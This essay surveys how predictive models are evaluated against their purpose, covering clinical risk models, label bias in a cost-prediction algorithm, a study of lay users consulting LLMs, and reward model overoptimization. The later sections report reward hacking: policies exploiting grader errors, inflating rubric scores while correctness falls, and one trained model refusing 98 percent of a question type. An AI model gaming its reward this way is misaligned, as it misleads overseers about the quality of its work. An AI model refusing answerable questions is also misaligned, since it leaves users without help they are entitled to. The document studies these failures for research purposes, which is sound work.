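The main example is ADNEX, a model that estimates the probability that an ovarian tumor is malignant, to help surgeons choose between an advanced and a conservative operation. Its AUROC was 0.91 in a test on 894 women, 434 of whom had a malignant tumor. But there were 23 percent more malignant tumors than the model predicted, and it underestimated the risk across almost the whole range.

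Despite its poor calibration, ADNEX was useful at the recommended threshold of 10 percent for advanced surgery. It flagged 414 of the 434 women with malignant tumors and 164 women with benign ones, for a net benefit of 0.44, compared with 0.43 for giving every woman the advanced operation. The difference looks small because false alarms carry little weight at this threshold, where one missed malignant tumor counts as much as nine unnecessary operations. Compared with operating on everyone, using ADNEX would have spared 296 women with benign tumors an unnecessary advanced operation and missed 20 malignant tumors. The misses offset 180 of the avoided operations, leaving a net gain of 116, or about 13 per 100 women.

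Van Calster and colleagues then adjusted ADNEX's probabilities to fit the new patients. This made the probabilities more correct, but accuracy at the 10 percent threshold fell. The adjustment put more women with malignant tumors above the threshold, but also more women with benign tumors.

For example, suppose a patient's true risk is 30 percent and the threshold for treatment is 10 percent. If a model gives the correct risk, the patient is treated, which counts as an error 70 percent of the time. If a model wrongly gives a risk of 5 percent, the patient is not treated, which counts as an error only 30 percent of the time. Statisticians call a measure proper if, on average, no false set of probabilities can score better than the true one. Accuracy is not proper at any threshold other than 50 percent.

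Van Calster and colleagues reviewed 32 performance measures. Seventeen are proper and also clearly measure either statistical performance or the value of decisions. Only F1 meets neither criterion. They recommend always reporting AUROC, a calibration plot, net benefit with a decision curve, and a plot of the predicted risks for patients with and without the event. The journal version of this guidance is *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models* (2025).

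AUROC and calibration remain useful for working out how to improve a model, but they can favor different models. In one comparison of prostate cancer models, the Sunnybrook model had a higher AUROC than the PCPT model (0.67 versus 0.61) but was somewhat miscalibrated. *Decision curve analysis: confidence intervals and hypothesis testing for net benefit* (Vickers et al., 2023) uses this example to argue for net benefit, which combines discrimination and calibration in a comparison of the decisions each model leads to.

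### Objections to net benefit

The formula for net benefit has terms only for treated patients, so it seems to leave out missed cases and healthy patients whom the clinic correctly does not treat. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) distinguishes the net benefit for treated patients from the net benefit for untreated patients, and defines an "overall net benefit".

Van Calster and colleagues reply that the formula already accounts for untreated patients. The harm of a false positive is measured against leaving a healthy patient untreated, and the benefit of a true positive is measured against missing the case. The example of the two rules confirms this. At a threshold of 10 percent, a missed case is nine times as bad as a false alarm. Counting only errors, rule A has a total harm of 60 × 9 + 20 = 560 and rule B has a total harm of 20 × 9 + 180 = 360. Rule B is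 better by 200 units, which equals about 22 found cases per 1,000 patients and matches the difference between 0.060 and 0.038. Reporting the results for untreated patients separately may make them easier to understand, but it cannot change which rule is better for a given threshold and group of patients.

In practice, people also disagree about the threshold. When the ADNEX researchers asked clinicians in different countries which thresholds were reasonable, the answers ranged from 5 to 40 percent. With a decision curve, clinicians often don't need to settle this disagreement. ADNEX had a higher net benefit than treating everyone or treating nobody across the whole range, so clinicians who preferred different thresholds could still agree to use it. Choosing between rules A and B is harder because their curves cross at 20 percent, in the middle of that range.

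Researchers also disagree about how to report the uncertainty in net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend confidence intervals for the other measures but note a debate about whether they make sense for net benefit. Vickers and colleagues prefer to calculate the probability that using the model is beneficial, and the value of collecting more data before deciding whether to use it.

Net benefit is easy to calculate because it requires only the test set and a threshold. In *Extensions to decision curve analysis*, Vickers, Cronin and colleagues (2008) found in simulations that repeated ten-fold cross-validation was the best way to correct net benefit for overfitting. But a cross-validated net benefit is still a score on held-out data. Using it brings the measure of error closer to the purpose but does not change the population, the recorded outcome or how people use the model.

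### Predicting costs instead of medical need

Every measure so far compares predictions with a recorded outcome, called the label. If the label is not what the user cares about, a model can predict it accurately and still support bad decisions.

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm used to manage the health of populations* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) examines a commercial algorithm that American health systems use to choose patients for programs offering extra nursing and primary care. The industry estimates that such tools are applied to about 200 million people a year. The algorithm used a year of insurance claims, but not race, to predict each patient's medical costs the following year. Health systems treated the predicted costs as a measure of medical need.

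The researchers had the scores, costs and health records of 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients at one large hospital. The algorithm's cost predictions were well calibrated for both groups. In the top 5 percent of scores, for example, Black patients went on to cost an average of $35,541 and White patients $34,059.

The score was much less fair as a prediction of health. Patients above the 97th percentile of scores automatically qualified for the program. At that score, Black patients had an average of 4.8 active chronic conditions and White patients had 3.8. Recorded diagnoses might depend on access to doctors, but laboratory tests and blood pressure readings showed the same pattern.

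This happened because Black patients cost about $1,800 a year less than White patients with the same number of chronic conditions. Obermeyer and colleagues attribute the gap to barriers such as transportation and work demands, and to differences in how the health system treats Black patients and how much they trust it. Because equally sick patients had different costs, an algorithm that predicted costs correctly had to give them different scores, and more data or a better fit would not have changed that.

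The researchers then trained three new models in the same way on different labels and tested them on a third of the data. The table describes the patients each model placed in the top 3 percent.

| Label used in training | Share of all costs | Share of all active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs (emergencies and hospital stays) | 14.2% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
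| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

Changing the label nearly doubled the share of Black patients among those at highest predicted risk, even though each model did reasonably well on the other models' labels. A developer who compared the models by how well they found expensive patients would have chosen the one that found the fewest chronic conditions.

Obermeyer and colleagues also estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients who automatically qualified from 17.7 to 46.5 percent. Their simulation replaced healthier White patients above the cutoff with sicker Black patients below it, based on the patients' actual health in the year being predicted. No real model would have that information in advance, so the figure is a better measure of the disparity's size than of the effect a new label would have.

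Doctors corrected only a small part of the problem. They reviewed patients above the 55th percentile and could recommend them for the program. Of those who enrolled, 19.2 percent were Black, compared with 18.3 percent if the program had picked patients at random within each band of scores. Picking the patients predicted to have the most chronic conditions within each band would have raised the Black share to 26.9 percent.

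The manufacturer confirmed the disparity in its own data on 3.7 million patients. Working with the researchers, it used the same data and training process but trained the model to predict an index of cost and health instead of future cost. This reduced the number of excess chronic conditions among Black patients, compared with White patients with the same scores, from 48,772 to 7,758, or by 84 percent.

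Predicting costs was an understandable choice because the programs aim partly to save money and the whole industry used the same label. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (2026) argues that this choice would have passed a conventional check of predictive validity. Some tests can now help developers choose between labels. *Detecting, Characterizing, and Mitigating Implicit and Explicit Racial Biases* (2025) reports that a method called AEquity needed only 1,024 patient records to find the least biased of the same three labels. But such a method can only compare recorded outcomes.

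Even a perfect measure of need might be the wrong label. According to *Risk scores, label bias, and everything but the kitchen sink* (2024), the programs have limited places, so the algorithm is meant to find the patients who would benefit most from extra care. Health systems assume that these are the patients with the greatest needs. Testing that assumption requires comparing outcomes for similar patients with and without the program.

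### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

Past records show what happened to patients under the treatment they received. If doctors start using a model to decide on treatment, some patients will be treated differently, and their outcomes may change too.

Doctors often give more treatment to patients with worse predicted outcomes, but sometimes they give less. In small cell lung cancer, for example, they use prognostic scores to avoid burdensome treatment that seems unlikely to help the patient. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such a policy can harm patients while the model appears to work better than before.

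A hypothetical hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from how fast a tumor is growing. Patients with fast-growing tumors usually die sooner, so the hospital stops treating them and continues to treat patients with slow-growing tumors. However, fast-growing tumors respond better to radiotherapy, so the hospital has withdrawn the treatment from the patients who benefited more from it.

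To see what happens to the AUROC, suppose the two groups are equally large. Suppose also that 70 percent of patients with slow-growing tumors survive for six months, with or without radiotherapy, while radiotherapy raises six-month survival from 30 to 50 percent among patients with fast-growing tumors.

1. The model learns from patients who all received radiotherapy, and correctly predicts better survival for those with slow-growing tumors. Its AUROC is 0.60.
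2. Under the new policy, only patients with fast-growing tumors lose their treatment. Nothing changes for the others.
3. Survival in the group with fast-growing tumors falls from 50 to 30 percent, so the difference between the groups grows from 20 to 40 percentage points.
4. A larger difference makes it easier to tell survivors from other patients by tumor growth, so the AUROC rises to 0.70.
5. The hospital tests the model again, finds that it discriminates better than before, and concludes that the new policy is a success.

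Even a highly accurate original model would not have prevented this harm. The harm depends on what radiotherapy does for the patients who lose it, and the model could not learn that from the hospital's records because they contain no untreated patients. Validating the model at another hospital that treats everyone would leave the same gap. Net benefit would not help either, because it assumes that finding a case has the same value for every patient. Van Calster and colleagues also say their guidance does not cover predictions of what would happen under a different treatment.

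The opposite can also happen. Suppose half of a clinic's patients have a 30 percent risk of a heart attack and the other half have a 10 percent risk. The clinic starts giving the higher-risk half a preventive drug that it has never offered before. The drug lowers their risk to 15 percent, while the other patients' risk stays the same.

| | Radiotherapy withdrawn | Preventive drug introduced |
|---|---|---|
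| Outcome in the affected group before | 50% survive | 30% have a heart attack |
| Outcome in the affected group after | 30% survive | 15% have a heart attack |
| AUROC before | 0.60 | 0.66 |
| AUROC after | 0.70 | 0.56 |
| Effect on patients | Harmful | Beneficial |

A clinic that monitored only the AUROC would keep the harmful policy and might abandon the beneficial one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues suggest that a similar effect could partly explain low scores for models already in use, such as the Epic sepsis alert.

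Calibration worsens in both examples, because the model's predictions for the affected group are wrong after the change. Van Amsterdam and colleagues prove that if a model is calibrated both before and after it starts to guide treatment, each group's outcomes must have stayed the same, either because the group's treatment did not change or because the change did not affect the outcome. They conclude that such a model is not useful for treatment decisions. This goes slightly too far, because a model could help a hospital stop giving an ineffective treatment and spare patients its side effects. But the theorem shows that poor calibration after deployment is not always a bad sign, and that good calibration is not evidence that a model has improved the outcome it predicts.

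The proofs cover a simple case, in which the model uses one yes-or-no feature and the hospital had previously treated either everyone or no one. Van Amsterdam and colleagues leave more realistic cases to later work. In simulations of the simple case, harmful policies sometimes raised the AUROC by more than 0.1, and this did not require unusually large treatment effects. The danger is greatest when doctors withdraw an effective treatment from patients with a poor prognosis. When they start giving high-risk patients a treatment that helps everyone, a fall in AUROC is the more likely problem.

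To find out whether using a model helps patients, they recommend a cluster randomized trial, in which randomly chosen caregivers have access to the model and others do not. The difference in outcomes between the two groups' patients is an estimate of the model's effect. They also advise developers who want to improve treatment decisions to predict each patient's outcome under each possible treatment. This requires either large randomized trials or records that include everything that influenced both the treatment and the outcome.

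### When people use the model

A model's advice affects outcomes only if people understand it and act on it. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2026) describes a randomized experiment with 1,298 adults in Britain. The experiment compared adults using language models, adults without them, and the same models working alone.

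Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a severe headache at the cinema, and agreed on the best response to each, from staying at home to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the medical conditions that could be relevant. Each participant imagined being the patient, chose a response and named the conditions they had considered. Three groups could each consult a different language model, either OpenAI's GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3 or Cohere's Command R+. A control group could use whatever they normally would at home, mostly internet searches and their own knowledge. The researchers collected 600 answers from each of the four groups.

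They also gave the full scenarios directly to the models. The table shows how often the models named at least one relevant condition, both alone and in conversation with participants, and how often they chose the best response when working alone.

| Model | Relevant condition, alone | Relevant condition, in conversation | Best response, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
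| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

The participants who used these models did much worse. In every group, less than 34.5 percent of their answers included a relevant condition, and less than 44.2 percent gave the best response. The control group chose the best response about as often, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high.

Information was lost at two points in the conversations. Participants often left out symptoms, so the models named a relevant condition less often than when given the whole scenario. In 16 of 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the participant's first message was incomplete. Even when a model named a relevant condition, participants often left it out of their answer. The models suggested an average of 2.2 conditions per conversation, only about a third of which were relevant, and participants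 were barely better than chance at picking out the right ones.

The models were partly at fault. Two participants described the symptoms of bleeding around the brain in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, while the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

The study has limits. The participants were not ill, and people with real symptoms might describe them better or take more care over the answer. The scenarios covered common conditions. The data date from August to October 2024, so they do not show how well people do with today's much stronger models. A model that asks better questions could recover much of the missing information. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether people using those models will do better too.

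The researchers tested the models on 236 questions in the style of medical licensing exams, covering the same conditions as the scenarios. The models usually scored above the approximate pass mark of 60 percent, but their scores were largely unrelated to how well participants did when using the models. In several cases, a model scored over 80 percent on the questions for a scenario while fewer than 20 percent of its users' answers were correct.

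The researchers also replaced the participants with language models playing patients. These simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7 percent of the time and chose the best response 57.3 percent of the time, considerably more often than the human participants. They also varied much less than people did. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, either all ten simulated patients chose the best response or none did. How often simulated patients chose the best response in a scenario was only weakly related to how often people did, and for naming relevant conditions there was no relationship.

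## Predicting preferences and training other models

In the studies of medical decisions, a person acted on the model's output. AI developers also build predictive models whose output they use directly to train another model. The most common kind is the reward model, which predicts which of two answers people would prefer.

To build one, developers collect pairs of answers to the same prompt and ask people to choose the better answer in each pair. The reward model r reads a prompt x and an answer y and returns a number, r(x, y). If y⁺ is the answer people chose and y⁻ the one they rejected, the model's probability for that choice is

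p = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(x, y⁺) − r(x, y⁻))).

Fitting the model means minimizing the average over all pairs of the loss

−log p = log(1 + e^(r(x, y⁻) − r(x, y⁺))).

If the chosen answer scores 2 points higher than the rejected one, p is 88 percent and the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 points lower, p is 12 percent and the loss is 2.13. Held-out accuracy is the share of new pairs in which the chosen answer gets the higher score.

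Developers then use the reward model to improve a language model, called the policy. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the policy writes answers, the reward model scores them, and a training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. A simpler method, best-of-n selection, leaves the policy unchanged. The policy writes n answers to each prompt, and the user receives the one with the highest score.

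When a reward model is used to train a policy, its scores influence which answers it has to score next, which does not happen in the held-out test. If the reward model overrates some kind of answer, the policy produces more of that kind, so the distribution of answers shifts away from the test set and toward the reward model's errors.

### One rare, overrated kind of answer

Suppose that one in 1,000 of a policy's answers is a confident invention with a true quality of 0, and that the quality of the others is spread evenly between 0 and 1. Reward model A ranks the ordinary answers perfectly but scores inventions above all of them. It misranks only pairs with exactly one invention, which make up 0.2 percent of random pairs, so its held-out accuracy is 99.8 percent. A test with 500 pairs would contain about one such pair.

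In best-of-n selection, A picks an invention whenever there is one. The chance that n answers include none is 0.999ⁿ, and the best of n ordinary answers has an average quality of n/(n + 1). The average quality of the selected answer is therefore

0.999ⁿ × n/(n + 1).

Reward model B gives inventions low scores, but it separates ordinary answers just into a better half and a worse half. It does no better than chance on pairs from the same half, so its accuracy is only about 75 percent.

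| Answers per prompt (n) | Chance that A picks an invention | Average quality with A | Average quality with B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 4 | 0.4% | 0.80 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.6% | 0.93 | 0.75 |
| 100 | 9.5% | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| 1,000 | 63% | 0.37 | 0.75 |
| 10,000 | almost 100% | 0.00 | 0.75 |

With A, quality peaks at 0.94 when n is about 31 and then falls, even though the average score of the selected answers keeps rising. Once n exceeds about 280, the less accurate reward model selects better answers.

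Errors about common answers have a different effect from errors about rare ones. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) calculates both cases exactly for a small set of possible outputs. When the reward was too high for rare, bad outputs, optimizing it first raised the true reward from 0.31 to 0.67 and then lowered it to 0.40. When the reward was too high for an output that was already common, the true reward fell from the start. Held-out pairs are also much more likely to reveal errors about common answers, because those answers appear in many of the pairs.

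### True quality as the score rises

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured this rise and fall in language models in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgments would have been too expensive, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people and called its scores "gold". It labeled 100,000 pairs of answers, and they kept 10 percent for testing. They trained smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, on the rest and optimized a policy against each. The gold score typically rose at first and then fell, while the smaller model's score kept rising.

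They expressed the amount of optimization as a distance d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the optimized policy and the original one. This divergence measures how much the probabilities of answers have changed. For best-of-n selection it equals log n − (n − 1)/n, or about 5.9 when n is 1,000. Two formulas fitted the gain in gold score well:

best-of-n: d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: d(α − β log d).

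Here α describes the early gains, and β describes how quickly the reward model's errors reduce them. The best-of-n gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and returns to zero at twice that distance. Gao and colleagues chose this formula from data with n up to 1,000 and then confirmed it with n up to 60,000. Larger reward models had a smaller β, so developers could optimize against them further before quality fell.

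Ordinary noise would not make quality fall. If a reward model's score is the true quality plus independent noise, both normally distributed with an average of zero, then answers with score s have an average quality of

s × Var(quality) / (Var(quality) + Var(noise)).

With equal variances, half of every gain in score is real, however high the score. For real quality to fall, there must be a different sort of error. For example, a reward model may learn that longer answers are better because this was true in its training pairs, then keep rewarding length in answers far longer than any it was trained on. Gao and colleagues consider such failures on unfamiliar answers the main reason for the decline.

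Some newer methods train the policy directly on preference pairs, without a separate reward model. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same formula describes how their results rise and fall, so leaving out the reward model does not remove the problem.

### How well accuracy predicts the result

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, fitted ten reward models to versions of one data set in which they had flipped different shares of the labels. They used each model in turn as the gold standard for the other nine, which gave 90 comparisons. In each comparison, they optimized one policy against the gold standard and another against the other model. They then measured how much each policy improved by the gold standard's score, and calculated the second policy's improvement as a fraction of the first's.

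The rank correlation between accuracy and this result was 0.75 for best-of-n selection and 0.61 for PPO, a widely used reinforcement learning algorithm. Wen and colleagues call the relationship weak, which seems to understate a correlation of 0.75, but reward models of similar accuracy did lead to quite different results. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.61 with best-of-n results on such prompts and only 0.15 with PPO results.

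The choice of test pairs also mattered. Accuracy was most informative for best-of-n selection when the test compared middling answers with poor ones, and for PPO when it compared good answers with middling ones. PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model soon has to distinguish among answers that are all fairly good.

The best evidence in favor of held-out accuracy comes from *RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark of 1,865 prompts. For most prompts, the reward model has to find the one correct answer among four. The researchers also had 113 reward models choose among 16 answers to each question from seven other benchmarks, on subjects such as mathematics, coding and factual knowledge. The correlation between a reward model's *RewardBench 2* score and the quality of its choices was 0.87. A developer who wants a reward model for best-of-16 selection can therefore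 learn a lot from this benchmark.

The benchmark score was less useful for reinforcement learning. Malik and colleagues used 17 of the reward models to train a policy with PPO. Reward models with low scores produced worse policies, but differences in score between 49.8 and 68.5 had little effect on the result. Some of the highest-scoring reward models hardly improved the policy because they had started from a different base model than the policy. Malik and colleagues say a good score is necessary but not sufficient for successful training. They advise developers to apply the method used to train a high-scoring reward model to their own base model, instead of using the finished reward model.

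A benchmark can also become less useful as reward models improve. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) reports that among top reward models, higher scores on the original RewardBench correlated with worse results after training. Malik and colleagues suspect that some developers had tuned their reward models to that benchmark.

### A perfectly accurate reward model that trains slowly

Accuracy depends only on the order of the scores, but reinforcement learning also depends on the gaps between them. Basic reinforcement learning makes an answer more likely in proportion to how far the answer's reward exceeds the policy's average reward for that prompt. Suppose a policy gives a good answer and a bad answer equally often. If the answers score 1 and 0, each is 0.5 from the average. If they score 0.51 and 0.49, the order is the same but each is only 0.01 from the average, so the training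 signal is 50 times weaker.

Multiplying all the scores by 50 would solve the problem here, but it would not help a reward model that gives widely different scores to answers the policy almost never produces and nearly equal scores to the likely ones. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, proved that the time needed for a given improvement in true reward grows at least in proportion to V^(−1/3), where V is the average variance of the rewards for the policy's initial answers. If V is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum time is 10 times longer.

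They tested this on a policy with 2.8 billion parameters, again treating a large reward model's scores as the true reward. They trained five reward models on different mixtures of the policy's own answers and answers from a public data set. They made a sixth by compressing the true scores without changing their order. The table shows four of the six and the true reward, all on the same scale.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's answers | Accuracy on the public answers | Variance |
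|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on the policy's answers only | 66% | 63% | 0.63 |
| Trained on half of each | 64% | 76% | 0.56 |
| Trained on public answers only | 59% | 76% | 0.31 |
| True scores, squeezed together | 100% | 100% | 0.11 |
| The true reward | 100% | 100% | 0.26 |

The squeezed model raised the true reward much more slowly than less accurate models did. Early in training, an imperfect reward model even worked better than the true reward. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with variance and 0.94 with variance and accuracy combined. Its correlation with accuracy alone was −0.28 on the policy's answers and −0.51 on the public ones. These last two values are negative partly because the set included the squeezed model, which Razin and colleagues built to make their point. They note that other sets of reward models can give a different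 pattern.

Accuracy matters more as training continues, because with an imperfect reward model the true reward levels off sooner and may then fall. Accuracy also matters more in best-of-n selection, which depends only on the order of the scores, so a perfectly accurate reward model is always the best choice.

The variance of the reward depends on the policy as well as on the reward model, so no single ranking of reward models can be right for every policy. Razin and colleagues used four public reward models, with scores from 65.4 to 90.9 on the original RewardBench, to train several policies, and found that the best reward model depended on the policy.

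### Language models as graders

Many developers now use a language model as the grader. It reads an answer, often writes out its reasoning, and gives a verdict. In *R-Align*, Lai, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared two such graders that scored 87.9 and 88.5 percent on RewardBench 2. The policy they trained with the first grader kept improving on tests of general ability, science, coding and following instructions. When they trained a policy with the second grader, its performance collapsed, although its reward rose steadily.

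Among correct verdicts on RewardBench 2, the first grader's reasons failed to match a reference explanation in 20 percent of cases, and the second grader's in 37 percent. In one example, a user describes a presentation that went terribly, and a grader chose the better, more sympathetic answer because it contained a bulleted list. A policy trained by the second grader could earn rewards with lists instead of sympathy. The two graders also differ in other ways, so this comparison alone does not prove that poor reasons caused the collapse.

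Having a grader reason before its verdict does not guarantee a better training signal. Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, trained graders of creative writing in five sizes. At every size, graders that reasoned first were more accurate on held-out pairs than graders that gave only a verdict. But when the graders were used to train policies, the verdict-only graders produced the policy with the higher peak rating in seven of eight settings, as judged by a larger reference model. In another experiment, a reasoning grader with 79.2 percent accuracy trained a better policy than a later version of the same grader with 82.3 percent accuracy.

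These results depend on the reference model, which also gave verdicts without reasoning and came from the same family as the graders. When Raychev and colleagues had a different model compare 80 pairs of stories, it chose the story from verdict-only training in 42, close to an even split. In one setting, 94 percent of the stories from the highest-rated policy began with the same line, so a high rating did not mean varied writing.

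Errors that share a pattern do more damage than isolated ones. *Blind Spots Travel, Knowledge Stays Home* (Yue, 2026) describes a grader that rejected 11 of the 12 correct training answers about capitals of former states. The model trained with that grader then refused to answer 98 percent of new questions of that type, but its overall accuracy did not reveal the loss. When a grader wrongly accepted an answer to a single question, the model memorized that answer but did not apply the error to other questions.

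Using a grader that is more accurate on average can still make a large difference. Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, 2026) trained policies on medical and scientific questions with graders that check each answer against a rubric, a list of criteria for that question. On medical answers from the untrained policy, the weak grader agreed with a panel of three leading models on 83 percent of criteria, and the strong grader agreed on 92 percent.

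In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the strong, more accurate grader was clearly the better one to train with. They looked at medical criteria for which the policy had just begun to get credit during training. With the weak grader, the whole panel rejected 39 percent of these new credits early in training and 65 percent later. With the strong grader, the share stayed between 15 and 21 percent. On a separate medical benchmark, the policy trained with the weak grader lost a quarter of its gains after step 200, while the policy trained with the strong grader kept improving.

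But even the strong grader could only check what the rubric contained. With the rubric, the panel preferred the trained policy's answers to the original's on 85.8 percent of medical prompts, but without it, the panel preferred the original's on 78.4 percent. On a seven-point scale, completeness had risen by 1.07 points, while factual correctness had fallen by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91. About 90 percent of the rubrics' weight rewarded answers for including something, and less than 9 percent penalized errors or unwanted content. As with the algorithm that predicted medical costs, predicting the label more accurately would not correct a poor choice of label.

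The form of a grader's verdicts also matters for training. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility*, compared true-or-false verdicts on each criterion with ratings from 0 to 10. With the stronger of their two graders, the ratings were less accurate but produced better policies in seven of eight comparisons, mostly by small margins. The ratings gave fewer answers the same reward, which fits Razin and colleagues' finding that training needs differences between scores.

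### Tests that come closer to the use

A simple improvement is to check the answers a reward model scores highest. In the earlier example, 100 random pairs would probably contain no inventions. But if the policy wrote 1,000 answers to each of 100 prompts, and people checked only the top-scoring answer to each, they would find about 63. *Whether or Where?* (2026) studies a test of this kind, based on how an answer's rank among a fixed set of candidates relates to its true quality.

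Another option is to give the reward model more answers to each prompt. When Wen and colleagues used five answers instead of two, the correlation between accuracy and the final result rose slightly, from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n selection and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) weights each ranking error by how much it would harm training, since some errors are harmless or helpful. This usually predicted the trained model's performance better than ordinary accuracy, but the correlation was sometimes still weak.

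It is less clear whether the test answers should come from the policy itself. Razin and colleagues found that reward models trained the policy poorly when they were accurate on public answers but not on the policy's own. Wen and colleagues, however, found no consistent benefit from testing on the policy's answers. One possible reason is that the policy's answers before training may not resemble its later ones.

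Developers can avoid that problem by repeating the test during training. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the policy's answers every 20 steps with both the training grader and a stronger model from another family. If the training grader's score rises while the stronger model's score falls, the policy is exploiting the training grader's errors. The stronger model can be wrong too, and using it repeatedly is expensive.

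Mahmoud and colleagues propose a check that needs no second grader. They show the policy the rubric, have it write answers, and calculate how likely the policy would have been to write the same answers without the rubric. In their four main training runs, this measure had a correlation of 0.91 to 0.97 with the panel's score, and the two peaked within 100 steps of each other. The training grader's score peaked at or near the end of every run, even when the panel's score had begun to fall much earlier.

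## How to choose validation criteria from a stated purpose

Before choosing a test for a reward model, a developer has to know whether the model will select answers or train a policy, because a score that predicts success in one use may not predict it in the other. The same is true of other models, so an evaluator should begin with the claim she wants the test results to support.

### The claim to test

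Parker (2009), in *Confirmation and adequacy-for-Purpose in Climate Modelling*, argued that when a climate model's output fits observations, the fit might confirm a hypothesis about the model's adequacy for a particular purpose, not the model itself. She was replying to the philosopher Elisabeth Lloyd, who argued in 2009 that many instances of fit confirm climate models, as scientists often say of models in general. Modelers usually know from the start that some of their assumptions are false. If they treat a good match with past temperatures as evidence for the whole model, they may also trust its rainfall projections, which the match did not test.

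In later work she defined two kinds of adequacy. A model is adequate in a single instance if using it on that occasion achieves the purpose. It is adequate for a type of use if certain people, using it in a certain way and in certain circumstances, would very probably achieve the purpose each time. Suppose forecasters want to predict whether a hurricane will push the sea above a dangerous level at points along the coast in the next 48 hours. One correct warning shows that their model was adequate on that occasion. To show that it is adequate for this type of use, they need a sample of forecasts made with their usual methods and equipment.

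On this view, adequacy depends on the user, the method and the circumstances as well as on how well the model matches the world. For example, a weather model may contain a simplification that amplifies common errors in the starting measurements. The same model might be good enough with a better way of estimating the starting conditions.

Bokulich and Parker (2021), in *Data models, representation and adequacy-for-purpose*, extend the idea to data. Wind makes a rain gauge collect too little rain. If a year's readings give a total within 8 percent of the truth, they are adequate for someone who needs to be within 10 percent but not for someone who needs to be within 5. The second person may still be able to use them if she has wind records and a reliable equation for the loss. A measurement known to be wrong can therefore serve a purpose if the user knows enough about the error.

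The purpose also determines which errors count. Marjolijn Haasnoot and colleagues built a model of the Rhine delta to compare Dutch water policies through the end of this century. They checked whether the model put the water levels of important lakes on the correct side of the thresholds where serious damage begins. They also needed the model to be fast enough to run for many policies within a few years. They could not test its long-range results directly, so they used indirect tests, such as checking whether changing the dikes in the model reduced flood damage by amounts experts found plausible.

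### Objections to judging models by purpose

Evaluators may find it too hard to establish that a model is adequate for its purpose. Parker (2024), in *Model Evaluation*, lists several obstacles, including scarce observations, opaque models, difficulty assessing parts of a model separately, and uncertainty about how to quantify quality. She suggests looking for a purpose for which adequacy is easier to establish. Climate scientists who cannot show that a model predicts warming to within a given margin may be able to show that it reveals changes that could happen. If they cannot establish adequacy for any purpose they care about, she thinks the problem is their limited knowledge, not the standard.

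An excellent model can be inadequate for a purpose because its users misread the output. This judgment applies only to those users in that setting, so it is less unfair than it may seem, and the best remedy may be to train them or redesign the display. A hospital needs to judge the model this way because its current staff will be treating the patients.

Other critics worry that the view neglects accuracy. Some scientists just want an accurate representation, and many would say that accuracy matters more than convenience. She replies that accurate representation can itself be a purpose, and that highly accurate models suit many purposes. But even a highly accurate model can't help with a decision due in a few months if it takes a year to run.

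Wallis (2026) raises a more practical difficulty in *A challenge for adequacy-for-purpose views of data modeling*. Using an example from the computational study of microbes, she argues that adequacy for purpose can stop being a good tool for evaluation when different people generate and use the data. The makers of a public data set may not know how others will use it, and the users may not know what choices the makers made. Similarly, a machine learning team that downloads a labeled collection of harmful messages can state its purpose precisely and still be unable to judge the labels if nobody recorded the raters' instructions.

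This challenge affects who can do the evaluation more than what it should establish. Makers can help by documenting how they collected and labeled the data. If they haven't, users can relabel a sample for their own purpose and check how often their labels match the original ones.

### What the word "validation" promises

Rykiel (1996), in *Testing ecological models*, notes that some authors consider model validation essential and others impossible. They disagree partly about what "validation" means. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, argued that nobody can verify a model of a natural system, meaning show that it is true. Such a model always depends on incomplete measurements and further assumptions, and two different models can produce the same output. Predictions that match the data therefore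 do not prove that a model is correct.

Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994) accepted a modest sense of "valid", meaning free of known or detectable flaws. They objected to official definitions such as the US Department of Energy's, under which validation shows that a model reflects how the real world behaves. They used "confirmation" for the support a model gets when its predictions match data, which is only partial. They recommended describing a model's performance relative to observations, other models and prior expectations, with words like "good", "fair" and "poor". Readers may then ask what the model is good or poor for.

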